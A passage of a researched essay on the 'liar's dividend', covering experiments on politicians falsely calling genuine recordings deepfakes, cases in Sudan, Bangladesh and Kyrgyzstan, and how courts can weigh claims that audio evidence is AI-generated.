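In the 2021 experiment, 44 per cent of people who read about the scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician. Among those who also read a denial, 32 to 34 per cent said this. Denials of written reports also raised support among people who favoured the other party. Blaming opponents raised support by 0.28 standard deviations in the politician's own party and by 0.17 in the opposing one. But people in the opposing party mostly moved from strongly disagreeing that they would support the politician to disagreeing, which would probably not change many votes.

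It is less clear that people believed the denials. In three of the experiments, belief in the scandal did not change significantly. The question was whether "the story about the politician" was true, and some participants may have taken this to mean the politician's version. In the last experiment, the question was whether the politician had really said the words. When the politician did not respond, 44 per cent thought so, compared with 36 per cent after the appeal to uncertainty and 35 per cent after the attack on opponents. This second question is the better measure, and the results suggest that a denial changed the minds of eight or nine people in every hundred.

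Talk of misinformation may not add much to a plain denial. In the third experiment, 2,996 people read an apology, a plain denial or the appeal to uncertainty. Support was 0.10 standard deviations higher after the appeal to uncertainty than after the apology. It was also 0.06 higher than after the plain denial, but that gap could easily be chance. Schiff and colleagues point out that plain denials may work better now that people know about fakes, which their design could not test.

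### Why video was harder to deny, and where sound fits

Denials of video failed in three tests out of four. The researchers had expected them to do worse than denials of text, because people tend to trust what they see and hear for themselves, whereas readers of a transcript have to trust whoever typed it.

Other features of the design may have widened the gap. Calling a video a deepfake implies that somebody made the effort to fabricate it, which is a bolder claim than saying that a story is false. Participants also found half of the videos somewhat familiar (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026, *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*), and people tend to believe things they have come across before.

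The only denial of video that worked blamed opponents and was tested in November 2022, just after the American midterm elections, when party feeling was high. Awareness of deepfakes had also grown, with the share of participants who had never heard of them falling from 22 per cent in the 2021 experiment to 8 per cent in late 2022. The two experiments also used different survey companies, so it is unclear which difference mattered. If growing awareness was the reason, denying a video has probably become easier since then.

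None of the five experiments tested audio alone, the form most disputed leaks take. A denial of audio probably works better than a denial of video and worse than a denial of text. Listeners hear what seems to be the politician's own voice, which is harder to dismiss than a reporter's summary. But audio gives them less to check than video does, and people mistake a lot of real speech for fakes, as Müller and Choong found. Schiff and colleagues mention an experiment in which fake audio was slightly more credible than fake video, though the difference was not significant. That experiment tested fakes rather than denials, so placing audio between text and video is an informed guess.

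### Germany and the Netherlands

Grohmann, Halle and Appel found a much larger effect for video in early 2024. They showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring their words, and asked them to imagine seeing it on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a statement calling the video a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, they rated one politician 4.39 after the deepfake claim and 2.97 after the apology, and the other 4.07 and 3.01.

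These results conflict with the American ones less than they seem to. An apology confirms the misconduct, so a politician who apologises may look worse than one who says nothing. The German study had no silent politician for comparison, and Schiff and colleagues did not test an apology for a video. The German participants also could not vote for either politician and had probably never heard of them. The German study does add evidence that a false denial can make people doubt genuine footage. On another seven-point scale, where 4 meant undecided and 7 meant manipulated, participants rated one of the videos 5.21 after the deepfake claim and 4.09 after the apology.

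Someone other than the politician in the recording can make the accusation. In *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, Hameleers and Marquart (2023) showed 788 Dutch adults a genuine video in which Frans Timmermans, then a senior European Union official, promoted the EU's climate policy, the Green Deal. Some participants then read a forged fact-check, some read it three days later, and others never saw it. One version said the video contained inaccurate claims, and the other called it a deepfake made by the "climate lobby" to hide the truth.

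A fact-check calling the video inaccurate and one calling it a deepfake both made it less credible, and the effect was still present three days later. The deepfake claim reduced credibility about as much as the milder claim of inaccuracy, even though participants found it harder to believe. In a pretest, 108 people rated the video's credibility at 4.37 out of 7 with no fact-check, 3.84 after the claim of inaccuracy and 3.78 after the deepfake claim. An accusation can therefore create doubt even when it doesn't fully convince people.

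The main experiment was noisy, however. Three groups at first saw only the video, and two of them gave it significantly different ratings although the researchers had treated them identically. The deepfake accusation significantly lowered the video's ratings compared with two of those three groups. Support for the Green Deal did not change significantly in any group.

Hameleers and Marquart expected people who thought climate change unimportant to be the most receptive to accusations of fakery. Instead, the accusations reduced trust in the speech more among people who thought the issue urgent, probably because sceptics had less trust to lose. This should worry anyone whose supporters trust fact-checks, because a forger can copy the format. Party supporters in Ghana did so when they put "FAKE NEWS" stamps on true stories.

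Neither country is a good stand-in for one with weak institutions. Hameleers and Marquart chose the Netherlands partly because most people there trust established news sources. Nobody appears to have run a comparable experiment in Africa, Asia or Latin America, and the result is hard to predict. People who distrust the press may be quicker to accept that a leak is fake, but if they also distrust politicians they may be quicker to reject the denial, and Sudan has examples of both.

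### Mubarak Ardol's denial

Ardol denied the leaked call in a "joint public statement" on X in July 2023 with Nour al-Daem Taha, another politician whose voice was on the recording. According to Mohamed, the recording contained damaging remarks about the 2018 revolution and prominent political leaders. African Arguments dates the denial to June and describes a call in which Ardol mocked the head of the army and was willing to accept any offer from the army's enemy, the RSF.

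Mohamed collected the most-liked comments under Ardol's post and sorted 105 of them by whether they trusted it. Ninety-six (91.4 per cent) were distrustful, three were uncertain and two (1.9 per cent) trusted the post. Distrusting the post meant believing that the recording was real, as investigators also did.

The most common reason commenters gave for distrusting the claim was that AI could not have made such a recording. One pointed to three people talking over one another, with a navigation device audible in the background. Others recognised inside jokes and local slang. This was good reasoning in 2023, but software has since become better at all of these things. About 45 of the 96 distrustful comments made this argument, an estimate based on the published shares, which fit a total of 128 reasons, with up to three per comment.

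Many of the other comments were about Ardol. Commenters brought up his reputation, demanded that he stand by his words, or laughed at the official language of a "joint statement". One told him that nobody would bother to fake the voice of a man without status or influence.

For comparison, Mohamed sorted 106 comments under a post that did contain a fake. In March 2024 Jonny Gould, whom Mohamed describes as an Israeli news presenter, shared an AI-made recording in which Sudan's army chief, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, seemed to order attacks on civilians. Most comments (82.1 per cent) were again distrustful, while 9.4 per cent trusted the post. From these figures alone, Sudanese users might seem good at spotting fakes.

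The reasons are less encouraging, because distrust of Gould and his motives made up 37 per cent of them and suspicion of fakery only 10.3 per cent. About 24 of the comments that Mohamed classed as distrustful rejected Gould's account of the recording without questioning the recording itself, and some of them defended the orders as militarily sensible. If these are added to the ten comments that trusted the post, up to a third of the comments may have come from people who thought the fake was real. Mohamed concludes that people opposed the fake more because of their politics than because they could detect it, which would leave them vulnerable to a fake that suited their views.

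These figures describe popular comments on one platform and cannot measure Sudanese opinion. Mocking comments attract likes, and people who comment tend to be more political than those who only read. Mohamed also excluded comments containing profanity, which may have removed some of the angriest reactions. The distrust category combines judgements about the recording with judgements about the story told with it, so the totals for the two posts are not directly comparable.

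### The rumour that Hemedti was dead

Soon after the war began in April 2023, army supporters spread the claim that the RSF's commander, Hemedti, had died, which would mean that any new recording of him was fake. In May his Twitter account posted an audio message in Arabic, and users asked whether AI had made it. Witness arranged a forensic analysis, which found that the message was very likely authentic, according to Rest of World.

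That finding did little to stop the rumour. Some people said Hemedti's appearances were AI-generated, while others spoke of a twin, a double or a humanoid robot. Sudan Tribune (2026) describes a prominent pro-army media figure who broadcast an analysis of Hemedti's voiceprint and movements during an official appearance and claimed it showed a robot or a double. Untrained viewers would have found it hard to tell this performance from a real examination. Hemedti was alive, and from late December 2023 he toured African capitals and met several presidents, including Kenya's William Ruto and South Africa's Cyril Ramaphosa.

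Beam Reports published a survey about the rumour in February 2025. Of 378 respondents who had seen a video of Hemedti after hearing that he was dead, 52.6 per cent believed the video was real, according to Mohamed. The other 47.4 per cent either distrusted it or were unsure. Mohamed gives no breakdown, so it is unclear how many were convinced that the video was fake. Those who doubted it may not all have suspected AI, since they could have thought it showed a double or used old footage.

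Nearly half of these respondents doubted genuine footage, while hardly any commenters accepted Ardol's claim that a genuine recording was fake. The most likely explanation is that people in both cases believed what fitted their existing view of the man. Commenters who already thought Ardol dishonest did not want to hear that he was innocent. Many Sudanese had suffered at the hands of the RSF, and others hoped that its leader's death would end the war. When Beam Reports asked 557 people how they had felt on hearing the news, 33.1 per cent said happy.

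Doubt about Hemedti's videos was also more reasonable than doubt about Ardol's call. The RSF has used AI-enhanced imagery in its propaganda, according to Thomson Foundation's *Information Manipulation in Sudan*, so viewers had reason to suspect anything it released. Well-known politicians repeated the claim that Hemedti was dead, and his supposed absence lasted for months. Ardol, by contrast, issued one self-interested statement about a conversation that sounded natural. His denial was weak evidence, because he could be expected to deny the call even if it was real.

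The comparison cannot prove that existing distrust caused the difference. One set of figures comes from comments that other users had liked, and the other from a survey, which also reaches people who are unsure and would never post. A better test would be to ask the same people about recordings of several politicians, some of whom they liked.

The results of the American experiments differ slightly, since denials won some support from people in the opposing party. But those scandals involved former politicians and embarrassing remarks. People in a war have much more at stake, and a one-sentence denial from a politician they despise is unlikely to persuade them.

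### Doubting recordings in general

Warnings about deepfakes can make people suspicious of real material. *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (Tenhundfeld, Weber et al., 2024) reviews several studies of this problem. In one, a warning doubled the number of people who could pick out a deepfake, but almost 80 per cent still failed. In another, warnings led participants to assume that all the videos were fake. Mohamed reports a similar criticism, that games teaching people to recognise manipulation make players more sceptical of everything without making them better at telling true from false.

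Labels on individual items work better than general warnings. Tenhundfeld and colleagues showed 204 people, with an average age of 21.6, about 50 short clips of Joe Biden, each labelled as an actual video or a deepfake. Participants then read a list of statements and tried to remember which were real. They were right about 93.8 per cent of the fake statements and 84.2 per cent of the genuine ones, so they more often misremembered real statements as fake than fake statements as real.

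People who disliked Biden remembered the labels better, perhaps because they examined his words more critically. In Sudan, dislike misled people about Hemedti. The American participants had reliable labels and no reason to reject them, whereas supporters of each side in Sudan could dismiss the labeller as an enemy. Dislike may make people pay closer attention, but that only helps if they have accurate information.

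One false denial does not seem to lower trust in the news media as a whole. Schiff and colleagues found no significant effect in the four experiments that compared a denial with no response. Grohmann and colleagues found none either, although participants who thought the genuine video was fake tended to trust the media less (a correlation of −0.20). The link could run either way, because people who already distrust the media may be more likely to think a video is fake. Trust in the American experiments was already low, at 23 to 33 per cent in the control groups, so it had limited room to fall. None of these studies tested the effect of repeated denials, which would be closer to the situation Mbofana describes in Zimbabwe.

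Surveys of public trust seldom cover recordings, so they cannot show whether people believe a claim that one is fake. They do show that people in poorer countries can trust their institutions. In Namibia, 74 per cent of people report high trust in the election authorities, according to CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*. The same publication treats the 75 per cent who think journalists can report without government interference as evidence of trust in the media. This is weaker evidence, because people can think journalists are free and still not believe them.

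No survey appears to have asked people across several low-trust countries whether they would believe a leaked call, so we cannot tell whether the doubts about Hemedti reflect a general loss of faith in recordings or apply mainly to him. The comments on Ardol's post suggest that many Sudanese would still treat a recording as good evidence if its contents seemed plausible.

### When the denial is true

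In *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, Dan (2025) tested fakes that implicated an innocent politician in a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal. Among 2,085 participants, fake videos damaged the politician's reputation and made people less willing to vote for them, while text-only fakes did not. Whether the forger had used AI or ordinary editing made no difference, so a politician who correctly says that a clip is fake gains little by also proving which tool produced it.

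PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes an experiment in which fake videos harmed politicians' reputations even among viewers who recognised them as fakes. More than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands saw either a genuine speech or an altered one. In one altered speech, the American politician Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathise with the people who stormed the US Capitol. Schiff and colleagues had anticipated something like this when they warned that honest politicians might get no "truth-teller's dividend" from denying a fake video.

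Fact-checks reduced the damage in Dan's experiment. This suggests that an innocent politician should quickly look for someone else to confirm the denial, since people must weigh the politician's own statement against images that appear to show wrongdoing.

### Ceasing to care

Some of the benefit of a false denial may come from people who have no settled view about the recording. In the German study, Grohmann and colleagues estimated that participants' suspicion that the video was fake accounted for 0.20 points of denial's 1.22-point advantage over an apology, or about a sixth. The rest must have had other causes. Perhaps participants marked down the politician who admitted fault, or admired the one who fought back.

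Those reactions are different from indifference to the truth, which is harder to detect. Mohamed had a category for comments that treated a recording's authenticity as irrelevant, but at most four of the 105 comments on Ardol's post could fit it. That is weak evidence about the wider public, because people who don't care rarely write comments. The Dutch participants may have been closer to indifference. Their opinion of the Green Deal did not shift when they lost confidence in the speech promoting it, probably because they had never based their opinion on the speech.

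There is some evidence that people care whether a denial is true. In their second experiment, Schiff and colleagues showed some participants the false denial followed by a fact-check rejecting it. The denial alone had raised support by 0.08 standard deviations, a borderline significant result, but with the fact-check the gain almost disappeared. People who had stopped caring about the truth would have had no reason to withdraw their support. However, the effect was small, and the survey's participants had little reason to distrust the fact-checker. In Sudan, where fact-checkers often face accusations of bias, the same correction might have no effect.

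## Whether recordings still count in courts and official inquiries

Unlike voters, judges have to decide whether to use a disputed recording. They also have powers that fact-checkers lack, such as ordering a phone company to hand over its records or making an examiner explain a finding under oath.

### What a court needs from a recording

The rules differ between countries, but a careful court looks for four things before it relies on a disputed recording:

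- someone who can vouch for it, such as the person who made it or someone who was on the call
- a chain of custody
- expert evidence that the other side can challenge, which means seeing the file and the method and, ideally, calling an expert of its own
- corroboration, meaning independent evidence that fits the recording, such as call logs, documents or later events

An anonymous leak usually comes with nobody to vouch for it and no chain of custody. Experts can test the copy, but without the original file or the recording device they can rarely say firmly whether it is authentic. Corroboration is often the only support a leak can have in full, because it doesn't depend on who leaked the file.

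How much proof a court needs also depends on how it will use the recording. In Mauritius, one leaked clip was enough for the authorities to reopen the case of a death in custody, but a magistrate later refused to halt a trial on the basis of other leaked clips. Dashti draws a similar distinction for the International Criminal Court (ICC), whose judges can accept less proof for an arrest warrant than for a conviction, and less for a background image than for a lone recording of someone ordering a crime.

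Investigators can sometimes find a leaked call in the files of whoever recorded it, as prosecutors in Bangladesh did, and the court then no longer needs the leaker.

### Sheikh Hasina's phone calls

Sheikh Hasina had been prime minister of Bangladesh for 15 years when a student-led uprising drove her out on 5 August 2024, and she fled to India. Up to 1,400 people died in the unrest, according to United Nations investigators. Prosecutors charged her with crimes against humanity at the International Crimes Tribunal, a Bangladeshi court despite its name.

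In March 2025 an unknown person leaked a recording of a phone call dated 18 July 2024. A voice attributed to Hasina says that she has authorised the security forces to "use lethal weapons" and that "wherever they find [them], they will shoot". The recording came from the government's National Telecommunications Monitoring Centre, according to the BBC's *Ex-Bangladesh leader authorised deadly crackdown, leaked audio suggests* (2025).

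According to DigiBanglaTech's *Audio Allegations* (2025), the digital investigator Tanvir Hasan Zoha testified that he had seized 69 clips of Hasina's calls and the call records of three mobile numbers at the centre on 23 December 2024, before the leak. He sent one call to the police's forensic laboratory with known samples of the voices. On 16 January the laboratory said that the speakers were Hasina and her relative Sheikh Fazle Noor Taposh, then a mayor in Dhaka. The New Nation identifies the recording as the 18 July call that later circulated online.

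A voice match cannot rule out a clone, but the BBC also sent the leaked copy to Earshot, the non-profit that later examined some of the Honduran files. Earshot found no evidence of editing and thought the speech was highly unlikely to be synthetic. The rhythm, intonation and breathing sounded natural, and the background noise was consistent. Earshot also found hum from the mains electricity supply throughout, but concluded that someone had probably played the call through a speaker in a room and recorded it there, so the hum is evidence only about that second recording.

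The evidence around the call is more convincing. Police documents seen by the BBC show that officers deployed and used military-grade rifles across Dhaka in the days after it, and a former police chief testified that there had been an order to use lethal force. Together with the monitoring centre's copy and Earshot's analysis, this makes it very likely that the call is genuine.

### From "cannot confirm" to "manufactured"

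At first, a spokesperson for the Awami League, Hasina's party, told the BBC that the party could not confirm whether the tape was authentic, and denied that it showed any "unlawful intention". This left room to argue about what the words meant. The uncertainty was odd, because Hasina, the party's president, could have said whether she had made the call.

On 11 July 2025, days after the BBC's report, the party published a much stronger statement. Awami League's *How the BBC lied to readers about controversial prosecutors* (2025) says that scores of fake clips of Hasina's voice "have been manufactured", apparently by supporters of the interim government. The party offered no test of any clip to support this accusation. It complained that Earshot had written "highly unlikely" instead of "impossible", a word that no honest examiner could use about a leaked copy. It also said that the chief prosecutor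 had admitted supplying the audio to the BBC, but in the sentence it quoted, he said only that an investigator "recovered the audio".

The party had reason to distrust the court. It pointed out that the first lawyer appointed to defend Hasina had publicly campaigned for her to be sentenced to death, and that the authorities removed him only after people exposed this on social media. But this complaint does not show that the clips were fake, because a biased court can still receive a genuine recording.

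Another leaked recording had already led to Hasina's conviction for contempt of court. International IDEA's *Former Prime Minister sentenced for contempt of court* (2025) reports that on 2 July 2025 the tribunal sentenced her in her absence to six months in prison for allegedly dismissing the murder charges against her. The sentence would begin if she surrendered or the police arrested her.

### The trial and the judgment

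Hasina was tried in her absence. Her state-appointed lawyer, Amir Hossain, also represented the former home minister, Asaduzzaman Khan Kamal, and said he had not been in contact with her. In September 2025, after a police expert matched her voice in calls with a political ally, Hossain told the tribunal that AI had generated the recordings, according to The Daily Star's *‘Kneel and fire below the waist’* (2025). He called no expert to support this.

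On 17 November 2025 the tribunal sentenced Hasina to death on one charge and to imprisonment until her natural death on another. It also sentenced Kamal to death. The former police chief, Chowdhury Abdullah Al-Mamun, who had pleaded guilty and testified for the prosecution, received five years. Islam and Rubel (2025) report in *Ousted Bangladesh PM Sheikh Hasina sentenced to death for crimes against humanity* that the presiding judge said the defence had given no grounds for the objection to the calls, and that the police laboratory had found them genuine and not AI-generated.

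The audio mattered most to the gravest charge. The judges sentenced Hasina to death for her orders to use drones, helicopters and lethal weapons, which she seems to describe to Taposh in the recording, and for 12 killings that they said had followed from her orders. They also had Mamun's testimony, but he had heard of the order from Kamal, not from Hasina, so the recording was more direct evidence.

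The tribunal's use of another call was less convincing. On 14 July 2024 Hasina told Maksud Kamal, the vice-chancellor of Dhaka University, that the protesters were like the Razakars, who collaborated with Pakistan's army in Bangladesh's 1971 war of independence. She said that she had hanged Razakars and would do the same to the protesters. From this the judges concluded that she had already ordered killings by that date.

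The journalist David Bergman disputes this in the Prothom Alo article *Full ICT Tribunal judgment raises more questions about Hasina-Maksud conversation*. The finding depends on a Bengali phrase that can mean "I have told them", "I have already said" or "I have already ordered". The judges used "ordered" in their findings but "I have told you" in their transcript of the same call, without explaining the difference. Nobody testified that she had passed on such an order before the call. No protesters died on 15 July, and the prosecution's own case was that she authorised lethal weapons on 18 July. Bergman thinks the only order she clearly mentions is to remove students from their halls of residence.

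This was probably the defence's best argument, but Hossain did not make it. He claimed instead that the calls were fake, which left the prosecution's reading of them unchallenged. The Daily Star's opinion column *Evidence strong* (2025) says he should have either arranged an independent forensic test or contested what the words meant. However, he had received the evidence only five weeks before the trial began and had no experience of international criminal law.

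The tribunal may not have allowed an independent test. On 4 January 2026, in another case, two of Hasina's former colleagues, Anisul Huq and Salman F Rahman, asked for foreign experts to check the voices in a call that prosecutors were using against them. A bench under the same presiding judge refused, saying there was no scope for such testing at that stage, according to The Business Standard's *ICT rejects Anisul-Salman's plea to test call recordings by foreign experts*. The refusal kept them from getting the kind of evidence that the tribunal had faulted another defence team for lacking seven weeks earlier.

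### A genuine recording and an unfair trial

The authentication was also less independent than it should have been. The Financial Express' *‘Hasina ordered firing from helicopter’* reports that Zoha, who seized the clips, testified as a digital forensics expert while belonging to the prosecution team. The laboratory belonged to the police. Earshot was independent of the prosecution and the police, but it was working for the BBC and examined the leaked copy instead of the file from the monitoring centre.

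In *Accountability as Instrument*, Bangladeshi barrister Arafat Hosen Khan (2026) objects that the judges admitted the calls without holding a separate hearing on admissibility or requiring prosecutors to show that the interception was legal. Bangladesh's constitution protects the privacy of communications. The objection is serious, but it assumes that someone intercepted a real call, so it fits badly with the claim that AI made the recordings. An unlawful recording can still be accurate, and the ICC excludes evidence obtained by violating human rights only if the violation makes it unreliable or if using it would seriously damage the proceedings.

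Khan considers the whole verdict illegitimate, arguing that a court which had not tested the evidence properly was in no position to convict. Bergman told DW that a conviction was a reasonable outcome given the intercepted calls and the police chief's evidence, though he also criticised the poor defence and the decision to try Hasina in her absence. These views can be reconciled, because the evidence could support a conviction even if the court had not tested it properly.

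In July 2026 Human Rights Watch criticised the tribunal after monitoring more than a dozen of its cases. The tribunal had convicted 62 people of crimes against humanity since Hasina's fall, of whom 42 were absent from their trials and 16 received death sentences. A trial can begin three weeks after prosecutors disclose their evidence, and the tribunal limits how defence lawyers may question witnesses. The criticism does not concern the Hasina audio or suggest that the calls are fake. Authenticating the recordings would not have given Hasina a lawyer of her choice or time to prepare.

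Human Rights Watch also found copied testimony. In a case about killings in the city of Chittagong, one six-line passage accusing seven politicians appeared almost word for word in 14 witness statements. Witnesses corroborate one another only if their accounts are independent, so judges elsewhere who find copied passages like these should count them as one piece of evidence at most.

A recording also embarrassed the prosecutors in the Chittagong case. One defendant's lawyers gave journalists audio in which a tribunal prosecutor supposedly offered to arrange bail for 10 million taka, about 82,000 dollars. The prosecutor resigned. The chief prosecutor's office had not finished its investigation when the judges scheduled the trial for August.

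### Kyrgyzstan: a recording that served the authorities

Prosecutors in Bangladesh used recordings against a government that had already fallen, while in Kyrgyzstan a recording helped the authorities remove an opposition party from an election.

On 13 November 2024, four days before local council elections, a recording appeared on social media. Police said it seemed to capture Irina Karamushkina, who ran the Social Democrats' campaign headquarters, discussing vote-buying with a candidate. Orlova (2024), in *Police name reason for search at Social Democrats party headquarters*, reported that evening that police had opened a criminal case and searched the party's offices. The election commission then removed the party from the vote in the capital, Bishkek, and a court sent Karamushkina, the party leader Temirlan Sultanbekov and a third party figure to pre-trial detention.

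The police soon said that documents from the search confirmed that the party had paid voters 1,000 soms each, according to 24.kg's *Member of Social Democrats party Irina Karamushkina placed in detention facility*. If the documents are genuine, they could prove the bribery without the recording. But outsiders cannot check them, because the authorities classified the case as secret. Sultanbekov asked what could be secret about vote-buying and said the decision looked like an attempt to hide inconvenient facts.

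In a closed session on 24 April 2025, the court convicted the defendants but released them on probation. After they lost an appeal, the party could not run in that year's parliamentary election. Radio Azattyk's *Сот Темирлан Султанбековду жети жыл, Кадырбек Атамбаевди төрт жылга эркинен ажыратты* reports that on 8 October 2026 a court sentenced Sultanbekov to four years in prison in a second case, for a total of seven years with the earlier sentence. He has asked the president to let the public attend his appeal.

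The party's leaders rejected the accusation of bribery but, as far as anyone outside the courtroom can tell, did not claim that the recording was an AI fake. No expert finding about the recording is public, so whether it is genuine remains undecided. The dispute still shows how little a recording has to prove when police need only a reason to start a case. Police were searching the party's offices within hours, and the election was over long before a judge heard any evidence.

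Challenging official experts in Kyrgyzstan also carries risks. Human Rights Watch (2025) describes the case of Karabaev, a 27-year-old linguistics expert who wrote on Facebook that prosecutors systematically used fabricated expert conclusions against government critics. The authorities detained him in July 2024, used his posts as evidence against him, and won a conviction. His case was unrelated to the Social Democrats' recording, but it would give any local specialist a reason to refuse defence work.

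Foreign experts are one alternative. In 2021 a lawyer for Kursan Asanov, a former deputy interior minister, sent examiners in Moscow and Almaty a recording in which Asanov seemed to discuss seizing power. They concluded that someone had edited it and listed the edits second by second, according to *Seizure of power case* (Dzhumashova, 2021). The defence chose the examiners, so an outsider should want to see the full reports, but the prosecution's expert can at least check the listed times.

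### Synthetic doubt

Hossain's claim in Dhaka is an example of synthetic doubt, Dashti's term for an objection that evidence may be an AI product. The claim cost nothing to make, and it failed because the judges were willing to take the police laboratory's word. In a more careful court, it could have delayed the case and cost the prosecution a lot of money, even if it persuaded nobody.

No ICC chamber has yet ruled on a fully developed objection of this kind. Dashti proposes three stages for when one does:

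1. The side offering the recording explains what it is, where it came from and how people have stored it. The more the case depends on the recording, the fuller the explanation must be.
2. The side objecting gives a concrete reason to doubt this particular file. "AI exists" is not enough, and neither is a screenshot of a detector's score or the absence of a digital signature. A missing original, conflicting versions, inconsistent metadata or a documented detector alert about a particular passage would be enough.
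3. The judges choose a response in proportion to the doubt. They may order one side to disclose its files, hear an expert, give the recording less weight or, exceptionally, exclude it.

The same threshold applies to prosecutors who call a defendant's evidence fake.

One legal concern is that the second stage makes defendants prove their innocence, which the ICC's founding treaty forbids. Dashti answers that the objector only has to point to a problem, not prove that the file is fake. A defendant who fails can still argue that the recording deserves little weight, and the prosecution must still prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. ICC defendants already have to give notice if they plan to use an alibi, and this is not regarded as shifting the burden of proof.

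The strongest objection to the threshold is that a rich defendant can hire a laboratory to find an inconsistency in the metadata, while a poor one may not know what metadata is. If judges require an expert report to meet the threshold, they will silence the people most likely to face fabricated evidence. Dashti would lower the bar for anyone who lacks access to the original. Judges should consider ordering disclosure before they dismiss an objection as vague, and a poor defendant could begin with a documented preliminary sign of a problem. But somebody still has to pay for the full examination that follows. Dashti wants the court to have its own neutral experts, but accepts that the framework cannot give every defence team equal access to them.

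A lawyer with no budget could have met the threshold in Dhaka. Hossain could have pointed out that the leaked copy was a recording of a loudspeaker and that the expert who seized the calls worked for the prosecution. He could then have asked for the monitoring centre's files and an outside examiner. These steps probably would not have shown that the calls were fake, but the judges would have had to give a better answer.

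For leaks, the threshold has the opposite weakness. Objections to almost any leaked recording would meet it, because a missing original is itself a concrete reason for doubt. The second stage would therefore stop idle objections to well-documented police footage, but few objections to a phone call leaked anonymously. The outcome would then depend on the judges' discretion at the third stage, and where institutions are weak, the judges' independence may itself be in dispute.

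### Where laboratories are scarce

Preserving original recordings is the cheapest reform. Investigators would copy the file from the device before anyone analyses it, record its hash, keep edited or converted versions separate, and note which tool and version produced each test result. These steps don't need a laboratory, and they let a better-equipped examiner repeat the work years later. Zoha said in an interview that his team had made exact copies of seized devices and recorded their hashes.

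Investigators can only preserve recordings they can get. The best copies of Hasina's calls were in a state monitoring centre, and prosecutors obtained them after she had lost power. Mauritian police began building their case over the former government's listening equipment only after an election. A government that records calls can withhold or destroy the originals while it is in office. An independent archive might help, but a government willing to intercept calls illegally would probably not deposit the recordings there.

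Foreign experts appointed by the court could supply skill and distance from local politics. They would serve a poor defendant better than a right to hire experts, because the court would pay. In Honduras, however, Congress planned to send leaked files abroad even though its leader was supposedly on some of them. A fairer procedure would let both sides agree on the examiner, supply voice samples and receive the report at the same time. The tribunal in Dhaka could have granted Huq and Rahman's request on these terms with a delay of a few weeks.

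Corroborating a recording does not require a laboratory. Call records can show that two phones were connected at a given time, although not what the speakers said. Later events can support the words, as the deployment of rifles in Dhaka did. Corroboration would also help with problems that no audio test can solve. In the case of Hasina's ambiguous phrase on 14 July, it could help show whether anyone had received an order. However, the police often collect this evidence, and a corrupt force that cannot clone a voice can still plant a document or copy a statement. The defence must therefore be able to see the material and question the witnesses.

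Courts with few resources would do best to require originals and corroboration in every case, and to use foreign experts only when a recording is central to the case and other evidence cannot confirm it. Judges can treat a leaked recording with no original and no independent support as a reason to investigate, but should not convict on it. Even an investigation can do lasting harm just before a vote. An election commission could reduce that harm by leaving a party accused of bribery on the ballot until a court has heard the evidence in public, and taking away its seats afterwards if the charge is proven.
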